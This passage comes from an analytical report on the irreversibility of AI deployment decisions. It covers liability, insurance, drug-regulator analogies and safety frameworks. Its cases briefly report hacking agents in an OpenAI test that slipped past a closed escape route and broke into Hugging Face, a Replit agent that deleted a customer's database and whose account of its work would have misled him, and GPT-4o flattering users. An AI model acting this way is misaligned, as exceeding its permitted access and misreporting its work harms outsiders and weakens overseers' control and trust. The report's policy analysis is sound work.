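| **Anthropic delays its next model, 2026** | Reversible, apart from the time | The delay, at any time | Six weeks, and perhaps some of its lead | The public, if the risk falls; possibly rivals | Anthropic; people who would have benefited sooner |

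Most of these developers were right about whether they could stop what they had started, but misjudged what they could recall or repair. OpenAI's test of hacking agents is a partial exception, because the company closed one escape route and the agents found another.

### What made steps hard to undo

Copying was the main reason steps became irreversible. Once model weights, Grok's pictures and Hugging Face's private data had been copied, the people who had released them could not take them back. Knowledge is even harder to take back, because there may be no file to delete. OpenAI's agent posted a method to a public contest, and competitors who had read it kept using it after OpenAI closed the submission.

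Some harm to people is permanent even if nothing spreads, such as harm from a decision someone made on GPT-4o's bad advice. People can also come to depend on a product, so that switching it off harms them, as happened with GPT-4o. Finally, rivals respond to what a developer does, as Google did to ChatGPT, and withdrawing the product does not undo their response.

These obstacles develop at different speeds. People copied WizardLM 2 within hours, whereas users took months to become attached to GPT-4o. A developer that withdraws a product in its first week can therefore avoid most of the dependence but little of the copying. Copying is also easier to foresee. Any developer that publishes weights knows people will copy them, but OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular, so it could not have predicted how strongly Google would react.

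Recovery was most complete when all the changes were on the developer's own computers. Replit's customer got his data back, and Fable 5 returned intact.

### Who paid for underrating irreversibility

A developer that underestimates how hard a decision is to reverse often keeps the revenue while outsiders suffer the harm. Grok's image editing fits this pattern best, since X at first kept it available to paying customers while it harmed other people.

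The other cases fit the pattern less well. Replit's database deletion and GPT-4o's flattery harmed customers, who complained and got a response within days. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed an outsider, but OpenAI earned nothing from the test, and its mistake led to weeks of paused training and a lawsuit. GLM-5.3 may fit if Z.ai expected its safeguards to last. A hospital attacked with the model might never learn which model the attacker had used, let alone get compensation.

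### Who paid for overrating irreversibility

Google delayed its chatbot because it feared lasting damage to its users' trust, and it probably overestimated how irreversible that damage would be. Much of the harm from the delay fell on Google itself, but some fell on people who would have used the chatbot sooner. They are hard to identify because they don't know that they would have had better advice from a chatbot in the autumn of 2022. Someone who finds an altered photograph of herself, by contrast, can complain to a regulator.

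The people harmed by a cautious decision are not always the ones who made it. The US government ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5, but Anthropic and its customers lost out. Some of those affected were easy to identify because they were subscribers or defenders who already had access. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 mainly affected outside researchers. Replit's customer would have been harmed by the agent's error if he had believed the agent.

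A company that competes for customers therefore has a reason to avoid excessive caution. A government agency has less reason to, because people may blame it for allowing harm but seldom for delaying benefits.

### Making the developer pay

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can give a developer a reason to count other people's losses. The earlier worked example shows how much of the harm it has to cover. With a 10% chance of harm of 90 in each period, an irreversible launch earns 20 and does average harm of 18, while waiting is worth 9. A developer that pays a share *k* of the harm values the launch at:

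20 − 18k

It will wait only if *k* is more than 11/18, or about 61%. Liability can therefore lead to the right decision without covering all of the harm, but it has to cover most of it.

In practice the share may be much lower. Victims have to discover that an AI system harmed them and prove it, often with evidence that only the developer holds. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If a state government struggles to get the records, an individual is unlikely to do better.

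Courts may also require proof of fault, so it matters whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Making OpenAI give up its profits from risky practices, as the state asks, would make such risks less rewarding, but it would not by itself compensate Hugging Face. The profits from a risky test may also be far smaller than the harm.

### When the harm is more than a company can pay

Suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm it causes, but the developer has only 100. Irreversibly launching a harmful product does harm of 180, so the developer would pay 100 and leave 80 uncompensated. The launch is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the developer, so it goes ahead. It would make the same choice if the harm were 18,000, because it cannot lose more than it has.

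Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the premium equaled the average harm, an insurer would charge 18 for the irreversible launch, but 9 if the developer could withdraw the product after the first period. After paying the premium, the developer would have 2 from the irreversible launch or 10 from the reversible one, compared with 9 from waiting. It would launch if it could withdraw the product and otherwise wait, which is the right decision in both cases.

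A real insurer would not know that the chance of harm was 10%, and would have few past losses to estimate it from. It might also underestimate how hard a product would be to withdraw. One flaw in a widely used model could hurt thousands of policyholders' customers at once, so claims might exceed the insurer's own funds.

The largest risks could cost more than any of these companies has in cash. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market launch. The company is worth much more than that on paper, but its shares would presumably collapse if it caused such a disaster.

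Liability can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose that in each period users gain another 10 that the developer cannot charge for. An irreversible launch is now worth 22 to society and waiting is worth 18, but for a developer that pays for all the harm, launching is still worth 2 and waiting 9. The developer therefore waits, because it bears all the harm and receives only part of the benefit, not because it overrates irreversibility.

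### How drug regulators could weigh both errors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar choice. If it approves a drug that doesn't work, patients may suffer side effects for nothing, and if it rejects a drug that works, they go without treatment. Trials conventionally limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, regardless of the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the limit that would do patients the least harm overall.

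Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the method in a working paper of the same name. It has four steps:

1. **Estimate the harm from a wrong approval.** US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment give a figure of 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death.
2. **Estimate the harm from a wrong rejection.** This is the severity of the disease with existing treatments, or (D + Y)/(D + N), where D is annual deaths, Y is the years people live with disability, weighted by how bad it is, and N is the number of people who have the disease.
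3. **Add the harm from the trial itself.** Some participants take a drug that doesn't work. If the drug does work, each extra participant delays it for everyone else.
4. **Choose the trial size and approval threshold that minimise the average total.** The calculation assumes that a drug has a 50% chance of working before the trial starts.

The working paper gives results for 25 of the leading causes of death, including these:

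| Disease | Severity | Best limit on wrong approvals | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatic cancer** | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| **Cirrhosis of the liver** | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| **Alzheimer's disease** | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| **HIV/AIDS** | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| **Prostate cancer** | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too cautious for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The trial for pancreatic cancer is also the smallest, partly because delay harms each patient more and partly because fewer people have the disease.

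These figures imply a cutoff like the earlier one for the probability of irreversibility. Once the trial is over, the regulator should approve the drug if the probability that it works is higher than the harm from a wrong approval divided by the sum of the harms from a wrong approval and a wrong rejection. The cutoff is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer and about 58% for prostate cancer.

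### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference for AI is that the study uses a single fixed value for the harm from a wrong approval, whether the regulator could withdraw the drug after a year or could never withdraw it. An AI regulator would need separate figures for a hosted model and an open-weights model, even if the two had the same abilities.

It would also have much less data. Montazerhodjat and Lo could use national health statistics to estimate both harms, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm done by chatbots or hacking models. A trial tests one drug against one disease, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes and its developer may change it every few weeks.

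The two harms also fall on different people. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept the side effects of an unproven drug because she could benefit from it, but the women in Grok's pictures had no prospect of benefiting. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, while someone can use a published model to attack people in countries whose regulators never approved it.

The study's basic approach still applies. A single standard of caution for every AI product would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. If a regulator wrote down its estimates of both harms, other people could at least challenge them.

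### Written tests of irreversibility

Some developers and regulators have begun to write reversibility into their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the dangerous capabilities it tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk meets the last criterion if people would feel the harm at once or if there would be no feasible way to remedy it. This wording is useful because it also covers harm that arrives too quickly to stop, even if it could be repaired later.

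However, a risk has to meet all five criteria, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the harm in the seven cases so far would count as severe by that standard. The framework also leaves out persuasion, which OpenAI says does not meet the criteria and needs solutions across society. Nine days after the date on this version, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

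The framework handles open weights better. It lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment, and under it testers should consider retraining the model as an attacker could. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss in this way.

In May 2026 the company added OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. It covers manipulation and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But its rule for accepting remaining risk refers to the scale and probability of harm, not to whether it could be reversed. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

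In Europe, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. This covers permanent changes and those that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. That is more realistic than treating every change as either reversible or irreversible, but the code doesn't specify how much weight irreversibility should have.

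The code also suggests that developers widen access in steps and hold back weights at first. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", but these steps help little once people have downloaded the weights. Developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, so the deadlines do not depend only on how permanent the harm is.

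Under the code, an incident can count as "resolved" even if harm remains, as long as the developer has repaired what it could and dealt with the risk of further harm. That is a sensible way to close a file, but "resolved" in a report does not necessarily mean that the victims have recovered.

Many companies have also written down when they would halt deployment or development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve developers' policies, and for halting development in eight. xAI was among the nine, and it still launched Grok's image editing. These policies mainly cover extreme risks such as biological weapons, so a company can follow its policy closely and still underestimate the irreversibility of an ordinary product.

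### Questions for classifying a decision

The cases suggest five questions for a developer to answer before it acts:

1. If this goes wrong, what will need undoing: continued use, copies and knowledge that have spread, or harm to people?
2. Who controls each of those things?
3. How long will it take to notice the problem and respond, and how much could happen by then?
4. Can the people who would be harmed make the developer respond?
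5. What would waiting lose for good, and what would the developer learn from it?

The answers matter only if the decision depends on reversibility, which in the worked example it did only for a middle range of harm.

For Grok's image editing, the answers are clearly in favour of checking first. xAI would have needed to undo the spread of sexual pictures and the distress they caused, and it did not control the saved copies. Grok replied publicly within moments, so many people would have seen the pictures before even a same-day response. The people in them had little influence over the company, and waiting a few days to test the feature would have done xAI very little harm.

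Anthropic's decision about Claude in 2022 is harder to judge. A launch would have given competitors knowledge that Anthropic could not take back, and the public would have had little power to stop a race. Both points support waiting, as does the time Anthropic gained for safety research. But by waiting, Anthropic also risked losing the consumer market. Its choice therefore depended on how soon someone else would launch a chatbot, which it could only guess.
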